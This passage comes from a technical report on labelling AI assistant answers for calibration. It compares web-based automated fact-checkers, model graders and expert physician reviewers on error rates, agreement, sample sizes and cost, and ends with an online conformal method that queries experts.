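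The argument for counting undecided claims as wrong is that fabrications tend to be undecided. If an assistant invents a book, there is probably no page saying the book doesn't exist. An operator who counts undecided claims as right will therefore miss many of the fabrications language models are known for.

The strict rule also produces many false alarms. If a quarter of the 135 undecided claims in Song and colleagues' sample were false and every supported claim were true, the rule would mark 101 of 277 true claims wrong, a false-alarm rate of 36%. At that rate, an uncorrected loop with a 10% target would stop answering altogether.

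Leaving the undecided claims unlabelled avoids both mistakes but brings back selective labelling. The operator then knows only that the true error rate is between the rates in the top and bottom rows of the table.

Developers often choose the strict rule for reasons unrelated to calibration. Song and colleagues merged "contradicted" and "undecided" into a single "unsupported" category because so few claims were contradicted. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?*, told their labelling model to answer "false" whenever the reference text contradicted a claim, failed to support it well or left it ambiguous. One worked example in their instructions concerns Michael Scott, a character in the American sitcom *The Office*. It marks as false the claim that he founded the Michael Scott Paper Company because the reference text doesn't mention the company,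 even though he does found it in the series.

### Known answers and open questions

Automatic grading has a much better reputation than these figures support, partly because many tests give the grader the right answer. Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026), in *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare short answers with reference answers. Two people did the same for 400 of them without seeing the model's labels. The model agreed with them about as often as they agreed with each other. In a similar task, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, found 98.2% agreement between graders built on Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, though that figure compares the models only with each other.

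Agreement is lower when there is no reference answer, among people as well as between people and models.

| Task | Who agreed | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Short answer against a known answer (Chauhan and colleagues) | Two people | 97.5% |
| The same | Model with each person | 98.8% and 96.2% |
| Claim against the deciding passage (Niwa and colleagues) | Original label and two new annotators | 94% |
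| Claim against ten search results (Song and colleagues) | Three people, unanimous | 82% |
| Claim from a biography (Chen and colleagues) | Two people | 73.0% |
| The same | Model with each person | 76.5% and 77.0% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the tasks use different numbers of labels and three people are less likely to agree unanimously than two. But the trend makes sense, because people given ten search results have to choose which to believe and decide how much support is enough, instead of just reading the deciding passage.

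Chen and colleagues conclude that their model, GPT-5 nano, is on a par with individual human annotators. That is fair, but matching one annotator is a low standard for calibration labels. The two student annotators disagreed on 27% of the 200 claims. One of them must have been wrong each time, so their average error rate was at least 13.5%. An operator who wants to keep errors in answers to 10% could be relying on labels that are wrong more often than the answers.

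The figures also suggest that the model did better on the clearer cases. If every label was either true or false, then by rough calculation the model agreed with the students on about 87% of the claims on which the students agreed with each other. The remaining disagreements may come partly from inherently unclear claims.

### OpenAI's web-enabled grader

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes using a grader with web access to check for factual errors in answers to prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. People independently judged the claims that the grader had extracted and agreed with it 75% of the time. OpenAI then inspected the disagreements by hand and found that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the people did, which it took as a reason to trust the grader.

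OpenAI may well be right, since fatigue doesn't limit how many pages a program can open. But the inspection covered only the cases where the grader and the people disagreed, so it couldn't reveal errors that both had missed. The people also judged only claims that the grader had extracted, so they couldn't flag errors in anything it left out.

A single agreement figure also doesn't give the two error rates that a loop needs. Suppose 30 of 100 claims are false and the grader disagrees with people on 25. If those 25 are false claims that only the grader caught, it may have made no mistakes. If they are true claims that it wrongly rejected, its false-alarm rate is 36%. The card doesn't report the two kinds of disagreement separately.

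OpenAI mainly uses the grader to compare models, and grader errors matter less for that. The card reports that the share of claims with errors was 65% lower for GPT-5's reasoning model than for its predecessor, o3, and that 78% fewer responses contained a major error. Suppose one model is wrong on 10% of claims and another on 5%, and the grader has a false-alarm rate of 5% and a miss rate of 20% for both. The measured error rates would be 12.5% and 8.75%. The better model would still rank first, but its error rate would appear 30% lower instead of 50% lower. A calibration loop uses the error rates themselves, and both would be too high.

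OpenAI's later figures are much lower. According to the website Aigazine, the GPT-5.2 system card reported errors in 0.8% of the reasoning model's claims and at least one major error in 5.8% of its responses. The corresponding figures for GPT-5 were 1.1% and 7.3%. If these second-hand figures are right, the grader's false-alarm rate per claim can't be much above 0.8%, because the reported errors include false alarms. The grader could still miss many errors. If it missed half of them, the true error rate would be about 1.6% of claims.

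Evidently, this grader either doesn't follow the strict rule or decides far more claims than Song and colleagues' annotators could. If it left 42% of claims undecided and counted them as wrong, its error rate would be at least 42%, not near 1%.

Claimer's *Public evidence library* records OpenAI's 2026 claim that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts in medicine, law and finance. An operator can't use a relative reduction like this to decide where to set a threshold, because the error rate could have fallen from 20% to 9.5% or from 2% to 0.95%.

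### Support by a reference or factual correctness

The high agreement between graders and people on known answers also depends on asking both the same narrow question. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) distinguish two criteria that developers often confuse in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*. An answer is faithful to a reference if the reference supports every claim the answer makes. An answer is factually correct if none of its claims contradicts the reference and every specific claim, such as a name or date, is true.

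Faithfulness to a reference and factual correctness differ when an answer adds a true detail. For example, an assistant asked for the capital of Australia might reply that it is Canberra, which was founded in 1913. If the reference answer is just "Canberra", the added date makes the reply unfaithful, though still factually correct.

To measure the effect, Valjakka and colleagues took 300 questions from three standard collections and had three small open models answer each one. An annotator labelled all 900 answers for factual correctness, starting from the reference answer and consulting outside sources when needed. A second annotator independently labelled 300 of them, and the two agreed strongly (Cohen's kappa of 0.81).

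The researchers then had seven language models label the same answers, first using instructions based on faithfulness and then using instructions based on factual correctness. The error rates below cover four of the seven and combine the researchers' counts for the three answering models. The last row shows a program trained only to judge whether one text implies another.

| Grader | Criterion | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Agreement with annotator |
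|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Faithfulness | 76% | 1% | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | Correctness | 15% | 12% | 86% |
| GPT-5 mini | Faithfulness | 51% | 4% | 70% |
| GPT-5 mini | Correctness | 12% | 16% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Faithfulness | 17% | 11% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Correctness | 11% | 14% | 88% |
| Llama 3 8B | Faithfulness | 43% | 27% | 64% |
| Llama 3 8B | Correctness | 5% | 65% | 68% |
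| Text-implication program | Faithfulness | 94% | 1% | 47% |

With the faithfulness instructions, GPT-5.4 rejected three-quarters of the correct answers. Changing the criterion reduced this false-alarm rate to 15% but raised its miss rate. Claude Opus 4.7's results changed much less, apparently because it already applied the faithfulness instructions more leniently. An operator who replaces one strong grader with another could therefore see the false-alarm rate jump even with the same instructions and answers.

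The correctness instructions were also more detailed than the faithfulness instructions, which could have explained the improvement. Valjakka and colleagues tested this with GPT-5 mini by writing a detailed version of the faithfulness instructions and a short version of the correctness instructions. Only the criterion made a detectable difference. In another test, they removed the added details from answers and applied the faithfulness instructions again. The false-alarm rate fell from 52.9% to 23.2%, so the added details caused many of the false alarms, but not all.

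These graders compared answers with short references and did not search the web. A retrieved page contains far more than a one-word reference, so it will cover more of an answer's true details. The false-alarm rates above are therefore probably higher than a search-based checker would produce, but the same confusion can occur with a full page, as the Michael Scott example shows. The answers also came from small models that were wrong 45% of the time, which makes the test harder in some ways than ordinary use.

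The lowest false-alarm rate among the large models was about 11%, which is too high for an uncorrected loop with a 10% target. Llama 3 8B had a lower rate, but only by missing two-thirds of the errors.

This also explains why Chauhan and colleagues found near-perfect agreement on short answers. Their annotators and their grader both compared each answer with the reference. Valjakka and colleagues' annotator judged whether everything in the answer was true, which is closer to what a user needs.

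Faithfulness is the right criterion for some tasks. If a user asks for a summary of a contract, a true statement that isn't in the contract doesn't belong in the summary. The operator would need different instructions for such requests, and would need to keep their labels separate from those for general questions.

### Finding the evidence

Niwa and colleagues tested the step that Valjakka and colleagues left out, in which the checker finds the relevant text. They collected two answers to each of 85 questions from a pool of eleven models. A program split the answers into claims and searched for evidence on 1,397 approved domains, including those of government bodies, universities, newspapers and listed companies. The researchers excluded two fact-checking sites because they might have contained a ready-made verdict.

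They then asked six models to label each claim as supported, refuted or undecided. Four were open Japanese models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, and the other two were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5. The table gives macro-F1, which weights the three labels equally and accounts for both using a label wrongly and failing to use it where it applies. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing gets 0.31.

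| What the model received with the claim and its date | Four open models | GPT-5.1 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 0.42–0.49 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| The deciding passage | 0.67–0.75 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| A long extract from the right page | 0.58–0.68 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Short extracts from up to ten pages | 0.52–0.62 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| The same extracts, plus the question and full answer | 0.32–0.39 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

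The models performed fairly similarly when they were given the deciding passage. The gap widened when they had to choose among pages, though the two commercial models did almost as well as before. A test that supplies the right passage would therefore make a cheap checker look nearly as good as an expensive one. A real search would probably be harder still, because it can miss the deciding passage, which the extracts in this test always included if it existed.

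The four open models performed much worse when shown the whole conversation. Given the deciding passage, one of them labelled 54% of claims "supported", close to the true share. This rose to 93% when the researchers added the question and the full answer, although they had instructed the model to use these only to work out what the claim referred to. The model seems to have treated the answer as evidence for its own claims. In a calibration loop, this would produce a very high miss rate, and the assistant would appear to the operator to be hardly ever wrong.

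The checkers were also less accurate on the most important claims. All six models labelled claims that answered the question directly, about a quarter of the total, less accurately than supplementary ones, by between 4 and 12 percentage points. The difference was statistically significant for three models. When working from a long extract, Sonnet 5 had the highest overall accuracy, 74.6%, but its accuracy on direct answers was only 67.0%, compared with 70.7% for GPT-5.1. An operator who labels answers by their main claim, to avoid the false alarms that build up across eleven claims, therefore relies on less accurate verdicts.

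Timing affects the labels too. Niwa and colleagues judged that the answers to 46% of their questions could change, for example when a company changes its policy. They tied each label to the date they collected the evidence. An operator has to record when the assistant answered, because a check a month later could mark an answer as wrong even though it was right at the time. Giving models the date doesn't guarantee that they will use it. Doing so significantly changed the scores of three of the six models, and some scores fell.

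### When the answer and the check share a source

All of these tests compare a checker with people who had access to good evidence, but retrieved evidence can be wrong. Suppose a popular web page gives the wrong date for a treaty. The assistant finds the page and repeats the date. The checker then searches the same index, finds the same page and marks the claim "supported". Both programs have worked as designed, but the label shows only that the answer agrees with the page.

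An operator who overlooks errors copied from false pages can badly underestimate the checker's miss rate. If 100 answers are wrong, for example, 60 might contain the assistant's own mistakes and 40 might repeat a false page. A checker that catches 90% of the assistant's own mistakes and none of the copied ones would find 54 errors, for a miss rate of 46%. An operator who tested the same checker by planting mistakes in correct answers would measure a miss rate of 10%.

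Raising the abstention threshold may not prevent many copied errors, because an assistant is likely to be confident when a retrieved page states the answer. If a stricter threshold halves the assistant's own mistakes but leaves the copied ones, 70 errors remain and the checker finds 27 of them. Its miss rate rises to 61%, although the checker hasn't changed. Copied errors are also concentrated among the confident answers, which users are least likely to question.

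Using the same model to write and check answers can cause similar trouble even when no retrieved page is false. If the model misreads an ambiguous sentence while answering, it may misread it again while checking. It may also fill gaps in the evidence from memory, using the same false information that led to the error. In one test in OpenAI's card, o3 listed the claims in each answer and checked them with a browser, and some of the answers were its own. If o3 tended to miss its own mistakes, its reported error rate would be too low. The card reports that GPT-5's reasoning model made over five times fewer errors than o3, and in that case the true difference would be larger.

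Chauhan and colleagues tested for such favouritism and found no sign of it. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the annotators as well when grading its own answers as when grading GPT-4o's. But it had reference answers written by someone else, which greatly limit the effect of a shared belief, so we can infer little from this result about a model that has to find and interpret its own evidence.

A support check can even favor copying, because a copied sentence is easy to verify against its source whether or not the source is right. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) had people audit four search engines that write answers with citations. Only 51.5% of the sentences were fully supported by their citations, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they accompanied. The engines with the most accurate citations produced the answers that people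 found least useful. The researchers suggest this was because these engines often copied or closely paraphrased the cited pages.

These engines date from early 2023, and current ones may cite much better. But better citation wouldn't solve the problem of shared sources and could hide it, because an assistant that always reproduced its sources accurately would pass every check against them, even when those sources were wrong.

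An operator can reduce the overlap by giving the checker a different search index, a model from another developer and a list of trusted sources, such as Niwa and colleagues' list of approved domains. That list excludes anonymous blogs, but it approves whole domains, so an error that one newspaper publishes and others repeat can still get through. Counting supporting pages can't replace such a list, because ten pages that copied one press release amount to a single source.

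The human agreement figures above can't measure how often this happens, because human checkers usually search the same web. To estimate the rate, someone would have to compare answers with evidence that neither program used, such as original records or a specialist's knowledge.

### Time and cost

The published times suggest that an operator can check answers within seconds or minutes. Song and colleagues trained two small open models to extract and verify claims as VeriScore does. On one graphics processor, the first extracted the claims from a response in about 36 seconds, and the second verified each claim in about 0.7 seconds. When they ran SAFE with GPT-4, it was slower, taking 35 minutes to process 100 claims one after another, or 21 seconds per claim.

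Running VeriScore on 400 responses with OpenAI's models cost $1,038, or about $2.60 per response. For a response with 20 claims, that would be 13 cents per claim. These are 2024 prices, and a current model of similar quality is probably much cheaper to run. Checking every answer could still cost more than writing it, because each claim needs a separate search and verdict.

By comparison, Niwa and colleagues paid about $7.50 to have three annotators check each claim, or roughly $85 for an average-length answer. The operator could afford that for a sample of answers, but hardly for all of them.

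Chen and colleagues found that small models trained to judge whether one text implies another scored claims at least as well as prompted language models, with less than a hundredth of the computation. A similar program did poorly in Valjakka and colleagues' table, but this doesn't contradict the finding, because the two tests differed. Chen and colleagues gave their models references that contained enough to answer the question, and they counted a claim as true only if the reference supported it. Valjakka and colleagues gave their program only short reference answers and judged its verdicts by a different criterion.

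These checkers have trouble with plausible falsehoods. Chen and colleagues used a model to turn true claims into false ones, for instance by changing a number slightly, and added them to the answers. They then used each checker's scores to remove doubtful claims, with a cut-off fitted to ordinary answers. As the share of altered claims grew, the filtered answers fell below their target for factual accuracy. Including altered claims when fitting the cut-off brought accuracy back to the target, but the stricter cut-off often removed every claim in an answer.

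### What search cannot settle

Search works best for claims that read like an encyclopedia entry. Song and colleagues looked at 80 claims from GPT-4o's answers and found that the supported ones usually matched a search result closely in wording or meaning. They found no direct evidence against the unsupported ones. One of these was that Japanese people encountered stuffed tigers before the Meiji era, which began in 1868. The researchers searched extensively and found nothing to confirm or refute it.

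Broad judgments are harder still to check. Another claim was that Germany "is maintaining its competitive edge in a rapidly changing global landscape". A checker would have to decide what counts as an edge and then weigh a large body of economic evidence, and two competent economists might reach different conclusions. Other claims are too vague to check. One mentioned a systematic review of nicotine research that appeared in a certain journal in 2019 but didn't give its title or authors.

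Such claims are common in the answers people want from an assistant, because explanations and advice consist largely of causes, comparisons and assessments. In Song and colleagues' sample, claims from biographies averaged 7 words, and claims from answers to "explain it simply" questions averaged 12. If a checker counts every unsettled claim as wrong, the calibration loop will make the assistant reluctant to explain things but not to state simple facts such as dates.

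Search can't settle private facts either, because no public page records them, so the operator has to rely on users for those.

Code and mathematics often allow a more direct check than search. Chauhan and colleagues labelled programs by running them against test cases, so they didn't need to find a page that discussed the same code. However, a program can pass all the test cases and still fail on an input they don't cover.

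## What does expert review add, and how much of it is needed?

An answer can be bad advice even if a search supports every claim in it. Suppose a user with back pain mentions that she takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and the assistant recommends ibuprofen. A search would confirm that ibuprofen relieves back pain, but a pharmacist would mark the answer wrong because taking ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of bleeding.

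Experts can also notice what an answer leaves out. A program that checks claims one by one can't, because when something is omitted there is no claim to check. Such a program also misses poor emphasis. For example, an answer about chest pain might discuss muscle strain for five paragraphs and mention heart attacks only in the last line. Nothing in it is false, but a worried reader may stop before reaching the mention of heart attacks.

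*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) evaluates a tool that reads clinicians' notes during a visit and warns of possible mistakes. In the study, at a network of Nairobi clinics called Penda Health, 108 physicians graded 5,666 randomly chosen visits on the patient's history, the tests, the diagnosis and the treatment. The grading form let them mark specific faults, such as a missing diagnosis (for example, anaemia that was visible in a blood test) or a diagnosis more specific than the record supported. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

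Those physicians were grading human clinicians. In a separate audit, Penda's quality team graded the output of an earlier version of the tool in 100 randomly chosen cases. The lowest score, 1, meant the output was actively harmful, which included recommending unnecessary tests or a treatment unsuited to the local setting. The team gave 64 outputs a 5, 21 a 4 and 14 a 3, and couldn't score one because the visit notes lacked enough detail. None of the 99 scored outputs was rated harmful, but the true rate could still be as high as 3%. The reviewers also worked for the organisation that was introducing the tool.

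### Do experts agree with each other?

Two physicians independently graded 1,387 of the Penda visits. They had training by video call and an agreed example of each score, but their agreement on whether a visit contained an error was low, with a kappa of 0.22 to 0.29 depending on the category.

The published results imply that physicians found a diagnostic error in roughly a third of visits. At that rate, a kappa of 0.23 for diagnosis means two physicians agreed about 67% of the time, compared with 56% expected by chance. When one reported an error, the other reported one too slightly less than half the time.

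We can convert this into false-alarm and miss rates if we assume that every visit has one correct verdict, that the physicians erred independently, and that they flagged about the right number of diagnoses overall. Each physician would then have flagged about 17% of the sound diagnoses (a) and missed about 35% of the wrong ones (b). Because a exceeds 10%, an uncorrected loop with a 10% target would eventually stop answering. Grading a chat may be easier because the reviewer can read all the information the assistant had, while these physicians had only a clinician's notes.

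Missing information increases disagreement between reviewers. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) analysed physicians' verdicts in HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations for testing models. Disagreement depended mostly on the case and very little on which physicians were grading. The odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high when the uncertainty came from missing information that someone could have supplied. For example, if physicians disagreed on 20% of complete cases, they would disagree on about 39% of cases with such a gap. Genuine medical ambiguity made no measurable difference. But missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so giving reviewers more context is unlikely to remove most of it.

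Asking reviewers a narrower question can raise agreement much more. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), two physicians read 95 simulated emergency-care conversations and judged whether the assistant had given in to the patient's demands. They disagreed on only three (kappa of 0.94). Agreement also varies with the type of case. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), physicians agreed with each other 77% of the time when scoring responses to one set of teaching cases and 88% of the time for a set from an emergency department.

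Kappa can also make good agreement look poor when nearly every verdict is the same. In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026), two clinicians rated labels that a model had attached to health questions. They gave identical scores 83–87% of the time, yet kappa was between 0.00 and 0.18 because almost all the labels were good. Raw agreement can be misleadingly high in the same situation. Two reviewers who each object to 3% of answers at random will agree on 94% of them, even though neither is detecting errors. An operator whose assistant rarely errs should therefore also check how often a second reviewer confirms an error that the first one reported. The two random reviewers would confirm only 3% of each other's reports.

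Some reviewers are stricter than others. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four AI judges and two clinicians decided whether medical answers were appropriate. All four AI judges passed 31 of the answers. One clinician accepted 84% of those and the other 74%, so the error rate was either 16% or 26%. The difference is only three answers, but it shows that whether a system meets a 10% error target can depend on which clinician reviews its answers. The results also show that a clinician may reject an answer that four models agree is appropriate.

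An operator might therefore prefer to use a model instead of physicians. At Penda, GPT-4.1 and o3 agreed with individual physicians slightly more often than the physicians agreed with each other. This doesn't prove that the models were better judges, because a rater who always gives the typical physician's score will agree with most physicians more often than a physician with unusual habits does. The tool reduced treatment errors by 19–22% according to the models' ratings, compared with 13% according to the physicians'. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study in which ratings by more than 400 physicians differed substantially from those of matched AI evaluators, and recommends testing an AI judge against physicians separately on each criterion. A model that is good at spotting missing facts may be poor at judging whether a treatment is appropriate.

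All of this evidence comes from medicine. Lawyers or engineers may agree more or less often, so an operator who relies on them would have to measure their rate of agreement.

### Anchoring, double review and adjudication

A reviewer who reads the assistant's answer before thinking about the question may judge the answer too kindly, an effect psychologists call anchoring. A confidence score next to the answer could strengthen this effect. People in the puzzle experiment by Poelitz and colleagues accepted far more wrong moves when the model expressed no doubt, but they weren't specialists judging their own subject, so the effect on experts could be much smaller.

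An operator can measure how seeing the confidence score affects reviewers' judgments by showing it to them for a random half of the answers. With about 430 answers in each half, a drop in the reported error rate from 15% to 10% would be just large enough to detect. It is safer to hide the confidence score, the model's name, the user's reaction and any automatic verdict from reviewers unless there is a reason to show them.

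Korom and colleagues didn't tell their reviewers which clinicians had the tool, or that the study was about a tool. This kept opinions about AI out of the grades. But the form showed the clinician's diagnosis, so reviewers could still anchor on it. To prevent anchoring, a reviewer would have to write down what a good answer should contain before reading the one given. This takes longer, but it makes omissions easier to spot.

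In blind double review, two experts grade the same answer without seeing each other's verdicts. If they disagree, someone has to settle the case, which is called adjudication. The table shows the results we would expect for 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, assuming each reviewer independently flags 5% of correct answers and misses 30% of wrong ones. These rates are invented.

| Procedure | Wrong answers flagged | Correct answers flagged | Reported error rate |
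|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 70 | 45 | 11.5% |
| Two reviewers, and a third like them settles disagreements | 78 | 7 | 8.5% |
| Two reviewers, and a panel that is always right settles disagreements | 91 | 2 | 9.3% |

The two reviewers disagree on about 128 answers, so adjudication adds only a modest amount of work. It makes individual labels much more reliable by removing most of the false alarms. But if the third reviewer is like the other two, the estimate of the overall error rate is no more accurate than a single reviewer's. It goes from 1.5 points too high to 1.5 points too low, because fewer false alarms remain to offset the misses. Even a perfect panel would not catch the nine wrong answers that both reviewers passed. In practice there would probably be more than nine, because experts with the same training are likely to overlook the same things.

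If the operator only needs the overall error rate, having two experts review each answer is a poor use of their time. For the same number of reviews, grading half as many answers twice each multiplies the variance of the estimate by 1 + kappa, an increase of about 25% at the level of agreement found at Penda. Korom and colleagues had a second physician grade about a quarter of the visits, which was enough to measure agreement without doubling the number of reviews.

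They also didn't adjudicate disagreements; when two physicians graded a visit, each verdict counted for half. An operator could do the same in the loop by setting e to 0.5 when reviewers split evenly. α would then limit the share of expert verdicts that are negative. This avoids forcing a single verdict on cases that may not have one. *Automated Evaluation can Distinguish the Good and Bad AI Responses* (2025), a study of answers to hospital patients' questions, predicts that some disagreement would remain even after practising clinicians had adjudicated, because questions are ambiguous and clinical judgment differs.

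### How many answers to review

The number of randomly chosen answers needed to estimate an error rate p to within a margin d, at 95% confidence, is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

For an error rate of 10% and a margin of two percentage points, this gives 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0004, or about 865 answers. Narrowing the margin to one point takes four times as many, about 3,460. The sample size needed hardly depends on the total number of answers, so 865 is enough for either a hundred thousand or a hundred million.

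This sample measures only the overall error rate. To check calibration, the operator needs enough answers in each confidence band. The margins in the next table assume that accuracy matches confidence and that 20%, 30% and 50% of answers fall into the three bands, as in the invented example at the start.

| Mean confidence | Reviews in a random 865 | Margin | Reviews for ±5 points | Reviews for ±2 points |
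|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 173 | ±7.5 points | 385 | 2,401 |
| 0.70 | 259 | ±5.6 points | 323 | 2,017 |
| 0.90 | 433 | ±2.8 points | 139 | 865 |
| Total | 865 | | 847 | 5,283 |

In that example, accuracy was ten points below confidence in the middle band and five points above it in the lowest. A plain random sample of 865 answers would probably reveal the gap in the middle band but could easily miss the one in the lowest. The operator could estimate accuracy in every band to within five points with about the same number of reviews by choosing how many answers to draw from each band. Estimating it to within two points would take about six times as many. Each topic or language that the operator wants to check separately also needs its own sample.

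The formula treats every verdict as correct. If reviewers flag 5% of correct answers and miss 30% of wrong ones, the Rogan–Gladen correction for known error rates divides by 0.65, which widens the margin. The operator would then need about 2,300 reviews to bring it back to two points, or about 7,000 with the error rates estimated above for the Penda physicians. Both figures leave out the uncertainty in the reviewers' error rates. Without the correction, reviewing more answers narrows the margin but doesn't remove the bias caused by reviewers' mistakes.

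A doctor who reviews fifty answers a week will take about 17 weeks to reach 865, and the developer may have replaced the model by then. One week's fifty answers give a margin of error of about eight percentage points, which is small enough to detect a large increase but not a rise from 10% to 13%.

### What the audit costs

Niwa and colleagues paid $7.50 per claim. At that rate, reviewing 865 answers with five claims each would cost about $32,000. Three checkers each spent about three minutes on a claim, so the review would take around 650 hours of their combined time. If the answers were as long as those in Niwa and colleagues' data, the review would cost about $73,000.

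The annotators weren't subject specialists, as far as the paper indicates. Niwa and colleagues describe them as native Japanese speakers working for a professional annotation company, even though medicine and health was the largest topic in the data. They compared claims with web pages. The $32,000 therefore pays for careful human fact-checking, which has many of the same limits as automatic fact-checking and would miss the warfarin.

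Specialists charge more per hour but don't have to split an answer into claims. Suppose a physician charges $150 an hour and takes ten minutes to review a whole answer. Both figures are assumptions. Reviewing each of the 865 answers once would take 144 hours and cost about $22,000, and double review about $43,000. The specialist audit would cost roughly as much as the fact-checking, while also covering omissions and emphasis. An operator could have both kinds of reviewer check a few dozen answers to see how many errors only the specialists find.

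### Random samples and complaints

Many operators would rather send experts the answers users complained about, since those are more likely to be wrong. Suppose an assistant gives 100,000 answers and 10,000 are wrong. Users complain about 3,000 of the wrong answers and 2,700 of the correct ones. Experts who reviewed all 5,700 complaints without error would find 53% of them justified.

That figure helps in deciding how seriously to take a complaint, and the review will find faults to fix. But experts can't calculate the error rate from it. The other 7,000 wrong answers are among the 94,300 that drew no complaint, and experts who never look at those can't tell whether they include 7,000 errors or 700. They can't calculate the users' miss rate either, because it depends on the same number.

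A random sample solves this because the operator sets each answer's probability of review using only recorded information. The operator can then divide each verdict by that probability, as with the inverse-probability weights for user feedback, except that here the probabilities are known instead of guessed. The probabilities can differ, but they must be above zero for every kind of answer, since weighting can't make up for a group that nobody reviews.

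In this example, using complaints to guide the sampling helps only a little, because most of the errors, and most of the uncertainty, are in the answers that drew no complaint. The most efficient way to divide 865 reviews is to sample 89 complaints and 776 other answers, which reduces the margin from 2.0 points to 1.8. Each reviewed complaint then represents about 64 complaints, and each of the other reviewed answers represents about 122 answers.

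People who don't agree to a review can drop out of a random sample without the operator noticing. Korom and colleagues could include only the 78% of eligible visits where the patient had consented to the use of their data. If an assistant's users are less willing to share conversations about their health or debts, the audit will provide little evidence about the assistant's answers on those topics.

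The other group is the questions that the assistant declined. Penda addressed a similar problem with what it called shadow mode. For clinicians without access to the tool, the software ran in the background and logged the warnings it would have given. An assistant could likewise write an answer to a declined question, hide it from the user and add it to the pool for review. A loop that has become too strict would then still get labels. Users would need to know that experts might read their questions, and the operator would pay for answers that no user sees.

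### Asking an expert instead of answering

An assistant could also send some questions to an expert and learn from the answers. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) studies a method it calls online conformal prediction with queries (OCPQ), which learns only from such answers. In each round, the program either outputs a set of candidate answers or asks for the correct one. It gets no feedback on the sets it outputs.

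The program starts with a model that gives each candidate a probability. A threshold m between 0 and 1 determines how far a candidate's probability can be below the highest one for the candidate to enter the set. At m = 0 the set contains only the top candidate, and at m = 1 it contains all of them, so a higher threshold is more cautious here. The software chooses from a fixed grid of thresholds. If the set contains the right answer, the threshold earns a reward of

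R = 1 − m(1 − β)

and otherwise it earns nothing. The operator picks β, which works roughly as the target coverage. With β = 0.9, a correct set earns 0.98 at m = 0.2 and 0.90 at m = 1, so the software has a reason to prefer small sets as long as they contain the answer.

The software keeps a running score for each threshold. In each round, it requests expert review with probability ε. If it does, it calculates the reward R that each threshold would have earned and adds 1 − (1 − R)/ε to that threshold's score. Otherwise, it adds 1 to every score and draws a threshold at random, favouring those with high scores. The learning rate η sets how strongly it favours them.

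Adding 1 in rounds where the software learned nothing may look odd, but it makes the scores right on average. The expected addition is

(1 − ε) × 1 + ε × (1 − (1 − R)/ε) = R

With ε = 0.01, the software asks about once in 100 rounds. A threshold that always earns 0.98 and one that always fails both gain 99 points in the other rounds. When the software asks, the first loses 1 point and ends at 98, while the second loses 99 and ends at zero. This result depends on the software choosing at random when to ask. If it asked mostly about hard questions and still used the average ε, thresholds that tend to fail on hard questions would score too low. The threshold m = 1 never fails, so its score would stay accurate, and the software would tend to choose sets that are too large.

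The rewards imply a lower bound on coverage. The threshold m = 1 always includes the right answer and gives a reward of β every round, so the best threshold gives at least βT over T rounds. The software's total reward is the best threshold's total minus the regret. Since the reward in any round is at most 1, the share of rounds in which the software outputs a correct set is at least β minus regret/T.

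Skalse and colleagues prove that with K thresholds in the grid, the expected regret is at most

ln(K)/η + εT + ηT/ε

The middle term accounts for rounds spent on queries, which produce no answer for the user and count as failures. The last term is the noise from asking too rarely. To balance them, Skalse and colleagues set ε to T^(−1/3), so the software asks about 10,000 times in a million rounds (1%) and about 100 times in a thousand rounds (10%). With six thresholds and a million rounds, expected coverage is at most 3.7 percentage points below β. With 10,000 rounds, it is at most 17 points below.

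Skalse and colleagues allow the query probability ε to vary between rounds and show that the last term then depends on the sum of 1/ε over all rounds. For a fixed number of queries, that sum is smallest when the probabilities are equal. Asking with probability 0.01 in each of two rounds gives a sum of 200, while probabilities of 0.005 and 0.015 give 267. This proves only that a constant rate gives the best guarantee of this form. A separate result shows that no method of choosing queries can make the worst-case regret grow more slowly than T^(2/3), except in the trivial case β = 1. A variable rate could still do better on real questions, where difficulty follows patterns that the software can learn.

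In tests on streams of images that differed from the model's training data, OCPQ's coverage always exceeded the theoretical minimum. It was often well above the target, which makes the sets larger than necessary. A second version, which lowers β after a period of excess coverage, got closer to the target.

OCPQ was also tested on requests to language models, which a small classifier sorted into one safe category and 13 kinds of risk. The classifier was trained on ordinary requests, and its accuracy fell from 79% on those to 59% on requests reworded to evade detection. On 6,404 of the reworded requests, OCPQ queried the correct category about 345 times. With β = 0.75 and 64 thresholds, its sets held three of the 14 categories on average. It output a set containing the correct category in 72% of all rounds, or about 76% of the rounds without a query. The adaptive method of Gibbs and Candès,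 which received the correct category after every request, achieved similar coverage with smaller sets, but the difference in size was modest given that OCPQ received only about one label in twenty.

These labels arrived immediately, but an expert's answer may be delayed. For delays of up to n rounds, Skalse and colleagues suggest running n copies of the software in turn, which multiplies the regret bound by the cube root of n. With a delay of 100 rounds, the guaranteed gap over a million rounds grows from 3.7 points to 17, and the query rate rises from 1% to 4.6% because each copy handles only 10,000 rounds. The proof also assumes that the questions don't depend on what the software did earlier, which is false if users react to its answers.

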